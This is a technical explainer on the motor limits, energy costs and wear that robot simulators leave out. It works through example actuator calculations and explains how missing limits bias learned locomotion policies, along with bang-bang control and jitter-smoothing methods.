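# Motor limits, energy costs and wear missing from robot simulators

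## What a robot simulator computes and what it leaves out

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot moves in response to forces on its joints. Engineers use simulators to train and check the controllers of walking machines and robot arms, because simulated falls don't damage hardware and one computer can simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once. A typical simulator models the robot's body in detail but its motors only crudely. It lets a joint apply any torque up to a fixed limit, at any speed and for any length of time, and it leaves out heating, battery drain and gear wear. A controller trained this way may learn motions that the real machine cannot perform, or can perform only until a motor overheats.

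A joint connects two rigid parts of a robot, called links, and lets them move relative to each other. A knee, for instance, turns about one axis. Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). A one-kilogram weight at the end of a horizontal bar one metre long puts about 10 N·m on the pivot. From here on, "actuator" means the motor, power electronics, gearbox and local controller that together drive a joint.

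Most of the controllers discussed here are policies, which are learned controllers, usually neural networks, that map sensor readings to commands. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the policy in simulation, scores the result with a formula called the reward, and adjusts the policy to raise the score. Each simulated run is called an episode, and running the trained policy on a real machine is called sim-to-real transfer.

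In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the Booster T1 humanoid robot in this way. The policy runs fifty times a second. It receives the joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, and the velocity commanded by the operator, and it outputs a target angle for each of 21 joints. The reward grows as the robot's velocity approaches the commanded one. Other terms reduce it for torque, energy use, abrupt changes of command and sliding feet, among other things. Training ran on 4,096 simulated robots at once, in episodes of at most 20 seconds, after which each robot restarts, in effect with fresh motors.

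### Torque as a free input

Most robot simulators solve some version of one equation. For a robot made of rigid links it reads

M(q) q̈ + h(q, q̇) = τ + J(q)ᵀ f

Here q is the list of joint angles, q̇ the joint speeds and q̈ the accelerations. The mass matrix M describes how strongly the robot's inertia resists acceleration in its current posture. The term h combines gravity with the forces that arise because moving links swing one another about. On the right, τ is the actuator torques, f is the contact forces, such as the ground pushing on a foot, and Jᵀ converts those forces into joint torques. For a walking robot, q also includes the position and orientation of the trunk, and the matching entries of τ are zero because no motor acts there. In words, inertia times acceleration, plus the effects of gravity and motion, equals what the actuators and the ground supply.

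At each step, the simulator takes the current angles and speeds and the actuator torque τ, computes the accelerations and contact forces, and advances time by a small amount, which is 5 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' work. The mass matrix, gravity and contact terms follow from the shape of the robot and its surroundings, but τ is supplied from outside, and the equation has a solution for any value of it. If τ is 5,000 N·m at a knee the size of a fist, the simulator correctly calculates an enormous acceleration.

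The policy seldom sets τ directly. Between the two usually sits a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which behaves like a spring and a damper:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

The constant k_p sets the stiffness and k_d sets the damping. The torque grows with the distance between the target angle and the actual angle, and the formula does not cap it. A policy can therefore produce a very large torque by outputting a target far from the joint's current angle. Any limit has to come from a separate rule.

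The only motor property on the left-hand side of the equation of motion is the inertia of the spinning rotor. A gearbox with ratio N makes that inertia appear N² times larger at the joint, and simulators add it to the mass matrix under the name "armature". The added inertia makes the joint accelerate more slowly, but it does not prevent the simulator from applying a torque that the real motor could not produce.

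### The chain of limits from battery to link

In the real machine, torque arrives at the end of a chain, and every part of the chain has a limit of its own.

The battery supplies all the motor drives with a shared voltage, called the bus voltage. A turning motor generates an opposing voltage, called back-EMF, which rises with speed and leaves less voltage to push current through the motor. The bus voltage therefore limits how fast the motor can turn. The formula for top speed in NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope* (2025), a specification for the company's physics engine PhysX, also includes a factor of about 0.9 because the drive electronics cannot pass on the full voltage. The battery's voltage drops as it empties, and dips briefly whenever several joints draw a lot of current at once.

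The drive electronics switch the supply voltage onto the motor and limit the current. Torque is very nearly proportional to current, so limiting the current also limits the torque. Many drives also limit how fast the current can change, so torque takes time to build up.

Current heats a motor's copper winding, so a motor can produce more torque briefly than it can sustain. Motor data sheets therefore give a continuous current, which the winding can carry indefinitely, and a peak current for short bursts. According to Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, the peak is typically five to ten times the continuous value. A simulator with a single torque limit has to base it on one or the other. If it uses the peak, a simulated robot can hold a deep squat indefinitely, but if it uses the continuous value, the robot loses jumps and hard recoveries that the real motor could manage. NVIDIA notes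 in its definition of a motor's maximum torque that it "depends on the duration of torque application", but the PhysX parameter doesn't include a duration.

The gearbox comes next and trades speed for torque. It has a torque rating and an input-speed rating, and either may be stricter than the motor's. Friction in the gearbox typically reduces the transmitted torque by 10 to 30%, according to Google DeepMind. The gearbox also has backlash, which is play between the gear teeth that lets the motor turn slightly without moving the joint. A gear that withstands a certain torque once may fail after a hundred thousand repetitions, and the backlash grows as the teeth wear. The link comes last, and a rigid-body simulator treats it as unbendable and unbreakable.

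These omissions need different fixes. A voltage or current limit is a constraint, and without it the simulator carries out commands that a real motor could not. Given the supply, the simulator can check the limit from the joint's present speed and torque alone. Temperature, battery charge and wear are states, which depend on everything the robot has done so far and change what it can do next. A fixed torque cap cannot replace them, because the correct cap would change from minute to minute.

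### What current simulators provide

Simulators usually load a robot from a description file. In URDF, the most common format, each ordinary rotating joint must have an effort value (its maximum torque) and a maximum velocity. These two fixed, independent limits are called a box limit. Under the rules in *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a page of documentation for the robot software ROS, if the limit is 30 N·m, the software reduces any larger command to 30 N·m. For NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim, a reply in the forum thread *UDRF Import Velocity and Effort Limits* confirms that the importer copies both numbers into the corresponding fields of PhysX, its physics engine. The file has no fields for voltage, heat or duration, so the simulator doesn't get them from it.

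Whether a box limit is too generous depends on how its maximum torque and speed were chosen, which the robot's model file does not show. Chen and colleagues measured how the torque of the T1's actuators falls with speed and put the corner of the box at the knee point of the curve, where the steep decline begins. For the robot's knee joint, this gave limits of 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s. Such a box excludes some fast, low-torque motion that the motor could produce, but the motor can reach nearly everything inside it. A box built from the peak torque and no-load speed on a data sheet includes combinations of torque and speed that the motor cannot reach.

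PhysX had no native motor model until 2025. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Modelling torque vs speed curve of motor*, a user named Dan asked how to make torque fall with speed and was told to write his own model. NVIDIA's "performance envelope" now lowers the available torque in a straight line as speed rises, and the available speed as torque rises. NVIDIA notes that it leaves out temperature, dynamic effects and high-frequency behaviour. The envelope is off by default. In NVIDIA's *Physx Joint Schema*, the actuator's default top speed is infinite, and the envelope's two slopes, joint friction and armature are all zero. The default cap on joint speed is a million degrees per second.

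Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots, runs on top of a physics engine. Its *isaaclab.actuators* module offers implicit and explicit actuator models. In implicit models, the physics engine applies an ideal proportional-derivative (PD) control law. Explicit models use separate code to compute the torque and limit it before it is applied. Developers of Orbit, Isaac Lab's predecessor, had already warned that this ideal drive "does not truly model how the drives work in the physical world".

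For implicit actuators, Isaac Lab ignores the `velocity_limit` setting, and only `velocity_limit_sim` has an effect. Existing projects are worth checking for this, because an engineer may have entered the right number under `velocity_limit` and still have no such limit. Even `velocity_limit_sim` does not model a motor. If the joint exceeds the limit, the physics engine brakes it, whether or not a real motor could.

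Isaac Lab's explicit `DCMotor` model reduces the available torque linearly with speed, reaching zero at the no-load speed, and caps it at `effort_limit`. Isaac Lab labels this cap "continuous torque" but defines it as the maximum for a short period. Data sheets list that maximum separately from continuous torque, which is what the motor can sustain. The two values differ by a factor of five or more, so the simulated torque limit depends heavily on which one the user entered.

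MuJoCo, Google DeepMind's simulator, goes furthest in modeling motors. Besides simple torque and position actuators, it now has a `dcmotor` actuator, which was added in version 3.7.0 according to URLab, a MuJoCo plug-in for the Unreal game engine. The `dcmotor` actuator computes torque from voltage, resistance and the motor constant. It can optionally include the delay as current builds up, winding temperature, the small torque ripple of a brushless motor and a detailed friction model. Backlash has to be modeled separately, using two joints in place of one.

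Google DeepMind also publishes a list of what `dcmotor` does not model. It includes the loss of torque per ampere at high current, heating of the motor's iron, the weakening of magnets as they warm, and thermal derating, in which real drives reduce the current as a winding approaches its maximum temperature. The company says that iron losses are small in most robot motors and that the magnet effect is often small. The missing derating is more serious, because a simulated motor can keep running at temperatures that would burn out the real one. In `dcmotor`, the only effect of a hotter winding is higher resistance, which lowers the torque available from a given voltage. The company's table of data-sheet entries lists the maximum winding temperature but gives no setting for it.

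There is no setting for gearbox losses either. Google DeepMind recommends lowering the motor constant by the gearbox efficiency, which gives the right loss of torque when the motor drives the load. But lowering the constant also reduces the back-EMF, which raises the simulated top speed.

`dcmotor` does not contain a battery model. Its voltage limit is a fixed number for each actuator, although a user can change it while the simulation runs and could therefore attach a battery model that lowers it as charge drains. `dcmotor` does not model wear either, since the only five quantities it can carry from one step to the next are the current, the temperature, a friction variable and two internal values of the controller.

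People may not use a good motor model even when one is available. mjlab, a robot-training framework built on MuJoCo, gives access to `dcmotor` with its thermal option, but mjlab's *Actuators* presents a PD position actuator with one fixed torque limit as "the most common starting point". One worked example there takes a torque limit of 88 N·m and a speed limit of 32 rad/s from the data sheet for a Unitree G1 humanoid motor, then builds an actuator that omits the speed limit.

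Newton, a newer open-source physics engine, models an actuator as an optional delay, followed by a control law and then any number of clamps on the resulting torque. One of the clamps reproduces the linear fall of torque with speed. According to Newton's *Actuators*, the first version has no gear or linkage model and leaves out inertia, friction and thermal effects in the actuator. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* explains that these actuators also work with PhysX, so a team using PhysX can adopt them without changing physics engines. The interface is still experimental. The clamps are optional, and an actuator without any has no torque limit of its own.

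### An example actuator

The calculations from here on use an invented knee actuator. Its motor constant is 0.2 N·m/A, so each ampere produces 0.2 N·m at the motor shaft. The winding has a resistance of 0.4 ohm, the supply is 48 V, and the drive limits the current to 30 A. A lossless 9:1 gear connects the motor to the joint.

Multiplying the current limit by the motor constant and the gear ratio gives the largest torque at the joint, 54 N·m. Dividing the supply voltage by the motor constant and the gear ratio gives the highest speed, 26.7 rad/s. Neither calculation uses the winding resistance. These two numbers are the box limit, and they are all that a URDF file would record about what the motor can do.

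## Telling a missing limit from a numerical error

When the example knee turns at 26 rad/s, back-EMF uses up 46.8 of the supply's 48 volts. The remaining 1.2 volts push 3 amperes through the winding, which gives 5.4 N·m at the joint. The box limit allows 54 N·m at that speed, ten times what the motor can produce.

When a robot performs worse than its simulation, the engineer does not know at first whether a missing limit is the reason. The simulator may have solved its equations inexactly, which is a numerical error. It may have solved them well but with the wrong mass or friction coefficient, which is a parameter error. Or the equations may leave out a constraint, such as the knee's falling torque, or a state, such as the charge left in the battery.

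Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, trace the uncertainty of simulations to numerical approximation, the model's inputs and the model's form, meaning the assumptions built into its equations. Verification estimates the numerical errors, and validation compares the simulation with measurements. Roache (1998), borrowing from Boehm and Blottner, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". A missing torque-speed limit is an error in the model's form, so a simulator without one can still pass every verification test.

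### Halving the timestep

Most numerical error in a robot simulation comes from advancing time in finite steps. Smaller steps reduce it, so the standard test is to repeat a motion with half the timestep and see how much the result changes.

Suppose the knee swings a lower leg with an inertia of 0.27 kg·m² from rest at full torque, without gravity. Under the box limit the leg accelerates at 54/0.27 = 200 rad/s², and the exact solution reaches 26 rad/s after 1.69 rad of travel. Many simulators use semi-implicit Euler, which updates the speed first and then moves the joint at the new speed for the whole step. This method gives 1.755 rad with a 5-millisecond step, 1.723 rad with 2.5 milliseconds and 1.706 rad with 1.25 milliseconds. The error halves each time the step is halved, as expected for this method.

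The real motor delivers full torque only up to 20 rad/s. Above that speed, torque falls linearly to zero at 26.7 rad/s, and the leg needs 2.85 rad (163 degrees) of travel to reach 26 rad/s. The simulated travel differs from this by more than 1 rad at every timestep, and halving the timestep slightly increases the error.

Conservation checks don't reveal the missing limit either. The simulated actuator does 54 × 1.69 = 91 joules of work, and the leg ends up with 91 joules of kinetic energy. Torque multiplied by time also matches the leg's angular momentum. The simulated motion obeys Newton's laws even if the real motor couldn't produce the torque, because the equation of motion takes the torque as given.

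A rigid-body simulator's energy check stops at the joint, so it doesn't detect when a motion needs more power than the battery can supply. At 26 rad/s and 54 N·m, the joint delivers 1,404 watts and the winding turns another 360 watts into heat. The total of 1,764 watts exceeds the 1,440 watts that a 48-volt supply provides at 30 amperes.

### Fitting and randomising the numbers

A mismatch between simulator and robot is a parameter error if some setting of the model's existing constants reproduces the measurements. An engineer can then fit those constants or use domain randomisation, which means training on simulated robots with many different masses, friction coefficients and other properties, in the hope that the real robot falls within the range. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) note in *Towards bridging the gap* that domain randomisation needs little real-world data but assumes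 that the rigid-body dynamics are accurate.

Adjusting mass or ground friction cannot make a motor's torque fall with speed. The closest substitute among the usual constants is viscous damping, a drag proportional to joint speed. A damping of 1.87 N·m per rad/s correctly leaves the example knee with a net 5.4 N·m at 26 rad/s. But it also removes 18.7 N·m at 10 rad/s, where the real motor still has its full torque, and it brakes a leg swinging freely at 20 rad/s with 37 N·m of drag that is absent from the real joint. Fitting the damping to slow motions alone would give a value of zero.

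If the best-fitting value shifts with the range of the data, that is a good sign that the equation is wrong. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) demonstrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. The model, y = βx, ignores friction. The machine actually loses a growing share of its work to friction as effort increases, following y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), where 0.65 is the true β. With unlimited data, the fitted β is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. More data reduces the uncertainty without correcting the estimate. On the highest range, 11 observations give 0.533 with an uncertainty of 0.023, and 91 observations give 0.528 with an uncertainty of 0.007.

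Statisticians have a name for what is left over. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that corrects for the mismatch remaining at even the best-fitting parameter values. In O'Hagan's notation,

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where z is the measurement, η the simulator's output for input x and parameters θ, and ε the measurement noise. The function δ is the model discrepancy, and the method estimates it from data.

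This works well inside the measured range and badly outside it. For any θ, however wrong, some δ makes the sum match reality, so we cannot separate the two from the data. Data from gentle walking also contain no information about δ in a sprint. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, recovered the true parameter values only when they supplied realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy. For a motor, the voltage calculation at the start of this section provides that knowledge by giving the shape of the missing term, so writing the term into the model makes more sense than hoping a statistical method will find it.

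### Direct tests for a limit and for a state

The quickest test for a missing limit is to command something outside the data sheet's limits. For example, one can spin the simulated knee at 26 rad/s, request 54 N·m and log the torque applied to the joint, which may differ from the commanded torque. If the logged torque is 54 N·m, the simulator does not enforce the limit, even if the configuration file includes it.

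Detecting a missing state takes two trials with the same command at the same joint angle and speed, one when the robot is fresh and one after long, hard work. A simulator that lacks the state produces the same response both times, but the real knee's response changes. At 22 rad/s, the knee can produce 37.8 N·m with a full 48-volt battery but only 10.8 N·m once the battery has sagged to 42 volts.

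The simulator computes what happens next as f(x, u), where x is the joint angles and speeds and u is the command. The real machine follows f(x, z, u), where z is charge, temperature or wear. If a policy senses only x, it cannot distinguish two moments with the same x and u but different z, even though they lead to different outcomes. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this state aliasing. A policy trained in a simulator without z does not encounter this aliasing during training.

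Randomising the motor's strength from one episode to the next helps a policy tolerate a weak motor, but it does not connect the motor's present strength with past effort. If the simulator picks a random supply voltage at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed, a robot that sprints throughout has as much voltage at the end as one that stands still, so the policy gains nothing by saving energy. Even with a battery in the model, a 20-second episode of walking barely drains it, so some training episodes have to start with the battery partly empty.

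### Why the bias is optimistic

The direction of a missing constraint's effect is known in advance, unlike that of most modelling errors. Let F be the set of motions the real machine can perform, S the set the simulator allows, and J(m) the reward for a motion m. Assume for now that the simulator is exact apart from one omitted constraint.

1. Omitting a constraint removes no motions, so S contains all of F.
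2. The best motion that the real machine can perform, m\*, is therefore also available in the simulator.
3. The simulator's best motion, m̂, is the best in all of S, so J(m̂) ≥ J(m\*). The simulated optimum is never worse than the true one.
4. If J(m̂) is strictly greater than J(m\*), then m̂ cannot belong to F, because m\* is the best motion there.

A simulator that omits a motor limit allows every motion the machine can perform, along with some it can't. Mathematicians call this a relaxation of the real problem. Whenever the omission raises the best achievable score, the motion that earns that score is one the machine cannot perform. A motion picked at random might well stay within the motor's limits, but an optimiser searches for high scores, and some of the highest come from motions the simulator should have ruled out.

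This argument does not always hold. Other errors in the simulator can lower the score and hide the effect, and reinforcement learning may find a good motion in S without finding the best one. The constraint also has to be missing from the simulator, not just set in the wrong place, because a conservative box like the one Chen and colleagues chose for the Booster T1 can make the simulated robot look worse than the real one.

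There is little direct evidence from robots. The best comes from *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained sprinting policies for a 36.5 kg four-legged robot with different motor models, then tested them in a second simulator with realistic limits. The policies trained with looser limits ran slower in that test: 11.0 m/s with a box limit, 11.7 m/s with a simple model in which torque falls with speed, and 12.4 m/s with the most restrictive model, which also includes a further loss of voltage at high speed. Tao and colleagues explain that the policy learns to use torque the motor cannot produce, and when the motor saturates, the robot runs short of power and starts to pitch.

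This supports the fourth step more than the third, because the paper does not list the speeds that each policy reached in its own training simulator. The comparison was also done entirely in simulation, with one figure per variant, and the most detailed motor model may have had an advantage if the test used similar limits. The paper reports hardware results only for the complete method, which reached 11.65 m/s outdoors.

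Numerical error, unlike a missing limit, can either help or hurt the robot. Roy and Oberkampf warn against treating it as random noise, because it behaves more like a bias in a measuring instrument and is the same on every repetition. In the leg swing above, it made the required travel too long, which put the robot at a slight disadvantage. In another motion it might add a little energy at every footfall. But an optimiser compares thousands of motions and keeps those in which the error happens to raise the reward, so in the motions it keeps, numerical error also makes the robot's performance look better than it is.

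If the numerical error in the reward is at most ε for every motion, the best simulated score exceeds the best true score by at most ε, and smaller timesteps reduce ε. Smaller timesteps do not fix a missing limit, because the gap between S and F does not depend on the timestep.

### Omitted dynamics and other border cases

Some errors don't fit neatly into the three categories. Many simulators leave out signal delay and flexibility in the gears, so their equations are wrong, but neither is a limit. Omitting the delay and flexibility changes how the robot responds to a command rather than only adding motions to the feasible set, so the relaxation argument can't be used to determine the sign of the error.

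Omitted dynamics can still be disastrous. By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while running, were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between command and response. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated a system that the controller's designer would have modeled as a single lag, with transfer function 2/(s + 1). They added a faster, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), that the design left out.

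With a constant command and a small steady oscillation added to the measured output, the system appeared to settle, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the whole system became unstable. A smaller oscillation only delayed the instability, which took about four times as long at half the amplitude. The proofs were correct, but one of their assumptions did not hold for this system. A safety proof for a robot can fail in the same way. The case also resembles the relaxation argument, because the adaptation, like an optimiser, moved the system to where the model was wrong.

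Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in an earlier report under the same title (1983) that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version accepted their use where a backup controller or another safeguard could guarantee stability. It also noted that a sufficiently varied input might prevent the drift, though perhaps only for very small modelling errors. In a commentary printed with it, Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring the input and switching the adaptation off when the signals carry too little information. Anderson later reviewed the example, along with other failures and their remedies, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*.

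Rohrs and colleagues thought it was futile to try to model every fast effect in a physical system, and they were probably right. A motor's voltage limit is much easier to model, since a few numbers from the data sheet describe most of it.

Another objection is that the same effect can be missing structure in one simulator and a number to fit in another. Bjelonic and colleagues fit one delay for the whole robot, plus inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each joint, typically about 49 numbers in all. Delay would be missing structure in a simulator that had none. They don't fit torque saturation, but treat it as a fixed part of the joint equation. Learned actuator models make the distinction harder to draw because they fit everything at once, and Tao and colleagues object that such models absorb several physical effects into one black box. Even formal definitions don't always separate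 the causes. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines discrepancy as the mismatch left when the true parameters are known, which would cover a coarse timestep as well as an absent limit.

The boundary between a missing limit and a numerical error depends on the model, but for any one simulator, either some setting of its existing numbers reproduces the machine's behaviour or none does, and this determines which repair can work. Without a voltage limit in the model, randomising the knee's maximum torque between 40 and 60 N·m produces only box-shaped torque-speed curves, all of them wrong at 26 rad/s. Once the model includes the voltage limit, randomising the supply between 42 and 48 volts moves the sloping part of the curve up and down, much as a draining battery does, and randomisation becomes a good tool. The ranges can still be too wide, since Tao and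 colleagues note that excessive randomisation lowers the performance a policy can reach.

The match also has to hold over the whole range the robot will work in. Bjelonic and colleagues recorded their fitting data with the robot's trunk fixed and its legs swinging freely, which isolates the joints from ground forces. A leg can swing like that without its motor coming near the torque limit, so a close fit to such data is good evidence about friction and delay but no evidence about how the motor behaves at full load.

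## Recognising behaviour that depends on a missing limit

Engineers often first suspect a missing limit when the simulated robot moves strangely. Its torques may switch between two extremes, its commands may oscillate many times a second, or it may be far too strong or fast for its size. All of these can also have other causes, so it helps to know what produces each one.

### Switching between extremes

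Bang-bang control uses only the largest and smallest values a controller is allowed. It is provably optimal for some tasks, even though it looks crude.

Suppose a block of mass 1 sits on a frictionless track. A motor can push it with any force u between −1 and 1, and the block has to travel a distance of 1, starting and ending at rest, in the least time. With position x and speed v, the motion follows

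ẋ = v,  v̇ = u

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from the 1950s, gives a condition that every optimal control must satisfy. It pairs each state variable with a second variable, called a costate, which measures how much a small change in that state would help. These combine into a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = −1 + p_x v + p_v u

The −1 is the penalty for each unit of time. At every instant, the optimal force u maximises H. Since H is linear in u, its maximum is at one end of the range, so u = 1 when p_v is positive and u = −1 when p_v is negative.

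The costates follow ṗ_x = −∂H/∂x = 0 and ṗ_v = −∂H/∂v = −p_x. So p_x is constant, and p_v is linear in time and crosses zero at most once. (p_v cannot be zero throughout, because H would then equal −1, and the principle requires H = 0 when the finishing time is free.) The motor therefore pushes at full force for the first half of the time and brakes at full force for the second half. The block covers a distance of 0.5 in the first unit of time and 0.5 in the second, so the move takes 2 units of time.

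Now suppose that effort has a price. Resistive heat grows with the square of the current, and therefore of the force, so the integral of u² over the motion stands for heat. The bang-bang move costs 1² × 2 = 2.0. If we instead fix the duration at T and minimise this integral, the Hamiltonian becomes

H = −u² + p_x v + p_v u

This is a curve with its peak at u = p_v/2. As p_v is still a straight line in time, the best force now falls steadily from a push to an equal and opposite brake:

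u(t) = (6/T²)(1 − 2t/T),  ∫u² dt = 12/T³

With T = 3, the heat is 12/27, or 0.44, and the force never exceeds 0.67. Taking 50% more time than T = 2 reduces the heat by 78%. The force limit matters only for durations below about 2.45. Between 2 and 2.45, the best force stays at the limit at the start and end and ramps in between.

For the example knee, swinging the 0.27 kg·m² lower leg through 1 rad at the full 54 N·m takes 0.141 seconds and puts 51 joules of heat into the winding. Allowing 0.212 seconds reduces the heat to 11 joules. The faster swing peaks at 14 rad/s, where the real motor still has its full torque, so the real knee can perform this bang-bang motion and should if only time matters. The simulator's torque cap is correct in this case, but heating the motor has no consequence in the simulation.

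The argument extends to whole robots, because the equation of motion is also linear in the torques. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) works through the general case. With no penalty on effort, the optimal action lies at an extreme. A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds zero as a third option, and a squared penalty generally gives intermediate values. If the action's coefficient in H stays at zero for a while, the principle does not determine the action, and the best solution may have to switch infinitely often.

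Seyde and colleagues then tested how far this holds in reinforcement learning, using four learning algorithms on eight simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a running four-legged robot. Policies normally draw each action from a bell curve over the whole range. The researchers restricted them to the maximum or minimum action, and the restricted policies generally performed as well as the originals.

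The ordinary policies were close to bang-bang anyway. Seyde and colleagues sorted the policies' actions over 1,000 steps into 11 bins, and on several tasks the actions were concentrated in the outermost bins. On a task whose reward did penalise effort, swinging up a pole on a cart, the policy used extreme actions to raise the pole and then near-zero actions to balance it, much as the theory predicts.

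To test whether extreme actions only help a policy explore during training, the team trained bang-bang policies, which use only the extreme values, to imitate ordinary policies that had finished training. The imitators did well on every task tested except the humanoid, so the ordinary policies had made little use of the values in between.

Bang-bang policies also handled changed masses and friction, delayed sensors and noisy readings as well as ordinary ones did. This is weak evidence about how they would perform on hardware, because none of these disturbances involved a motor limit. The robot's inertia smooths out the jumps in torque, and nothing in the simulation heats up or wears, so a policy that would ruin a gearbox can pass robustness tests of this kind.

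Penalising effort made the motions gentler but lowered the four-legged robot's score on the original task. Where rewards were rare, ordinary policies learned to save effort by doing almost nothing. Later work starts from the extreme actions. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) adapts the resolution of the available actions during training, and *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) refines it only where the policy's value estimates indicate a benefit.

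### Jitter

A bang-bang motion may need only one switch, whereas jitter means commands that change back and forth many times a second. Jitter has a separate cause. In most simulators, the motor delivers a new torque at once, and reversing the torque causes no wear. A real drive needs time to build up current. In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) attribute jitter to simulated motors that can produce any torque in any state.

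Jitter in the torque also has little effect on the reward, because the robot's inertia keeps the resulting motion small. Suppose the torque on the example knee alternates between +10 and −10 N·m at each of a policy's fifty steps per second. The lower leg rocks back and forth by only 0.2 degrees, which hardly affects a reward for walking speed. On a real robot, the motor winding would produce 12 watts of heat, and the load on the gear teeth would reverse fifty times a second.

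Jitter can arise without any missing limit, though. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem with no motor, inertia or noise. The policy is given its distance from a goal, and its action is added to its position, so the perfect action equals the distance. Because of the learning algorithm itself, the trained policies still learned something close to a two-valued switch and oscillated around the goal.

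Sensor noise is another cause, and *LipsNet++* lists it alongside policies that are not smooth. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a short formula. If the policy receives the true state s plus noise ε, its action a changes at the rate

da/dt = J ds/dt + J dε/dt

where J is the policy's sensitivity, meaning the change in action per unit change in input. The first term comes from the robot's actual movement and the second from noise. A very sensitive policy may look smooth in a noiseless simulator and rattle on the real robot.

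The usual remedy is an action-rate penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the difference between consecutive actions. The policy has to discover smooth behaviour by trial and error, and the engineer has to tune the weight. Mysore and colleagues instead put two terms directly into the function that training minimises, a method they call CAPS:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖,  L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

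Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄_t is a randomly shifted copy of the state s_t. The temporal term L_T keeps consecutive actions similar. The spatial term L_S keeps actions similar in similar states, which makes the policy less sensitive to noise.

Lipschitz-constrained policies use a related idea. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input. The method encourages this by penalising the squared gradient of the policy's log-probability with respect to its input. Chen, He and colleagues compared it with other remedies on a simulated humanoid. They measured action jitter as the third derivative of the commanded angles.

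| Training method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| Lipschitz penalty, five times stronger | 0.2 | 5.9 | 16.1 |

At the chosen strength, the Lipschitz penalty reduced jitter by 92% and energy use by 42%, but it also reduced the return by a tenth. The strongest setting made the robot sluggish.

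On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS reduced the average current to 4.9 amperes, from 22.9 with an earlier neural controller whose reward had been carefully tuned for smoothness in simulation. But the tracking error rose from 5.2 to 9.3 degrees per second. Mysore and colleagues also flew a conventional, hand-tuned controller, which drew 8.1 amperes with an error of 5.0 degrees per second, so most of the earlier neural controller's current did not improve its tracking.

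Some of the performance loss may be avoidable. Ahn and colleagues keep only the temporal term and steadily raise its weight from zero during training, so that the policy can learn the task before it learns to be smooth. Across ten combinations of benchmark task and learning algorithm, their smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell by 63% on average, and mean return did not fall in any of them. Strong spatial smoothing reduced return more than strong temporal smoothing did. Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier findings that an action-rate penalty can make oscillation worse when rewards are rare.

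Smoothing can also rule out motions that the hardware could perform. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Athena-WBC*, 2026) found that an 80 kg humanoid could not learn certain feasible, fast motions under the standard penalties on effort and abrupt commands, even when it trained only on the motions it had failed. For those motions, they removed these penalties, kept the penalties for exceeding physical limits such as torque and joint speed, and moved the smoothing into the training loss.

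Filtering the policy's output changes how the robot responds to commands, although it looks like the simpler fix. In Mysore and colleagues' toy problem, adding one type of filter to a trained policy caused a complete loss of control. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that the policy's raw output, before filtering, may oscillate even more. They also found that domain randomisation alone makes policies smoother.

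None of these regularisers restores a missing motor limit, because a smooth, steady command can still require more torque than the real motor can produce. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by setting explicit limits on torque, speed and acceleration. In simulation, these limits also made a humanoid's arms move more smoothly than reward terms did.

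### Impossible strength and speed

Some rewards encourage a policy to use as much torque as the simulator allows. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, by Fey, Margolis and colleagues, gives the example "throw the ball as far as you can". A policy rewarded for distance can throw farther in simulation by using torque that the real motors can't produce, whereas a policy trained to copy a recorded motion gains little from using more torque than the motion requires.

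*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Karl Sims, 1994) is an early and famous case of optimisation in a physics simulator. Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of block-built creatures that swam, walked and jumped. Without a limit, the optimiser could have made the bodies arbitrarily strong, so Sims tied the maximum strength of each joint to the cross-section of the parts it connected. Doubling every length of a creature then multiplied its strength by four but its mass by eight, so large creatures had to be weak for their mass, as large animals are.

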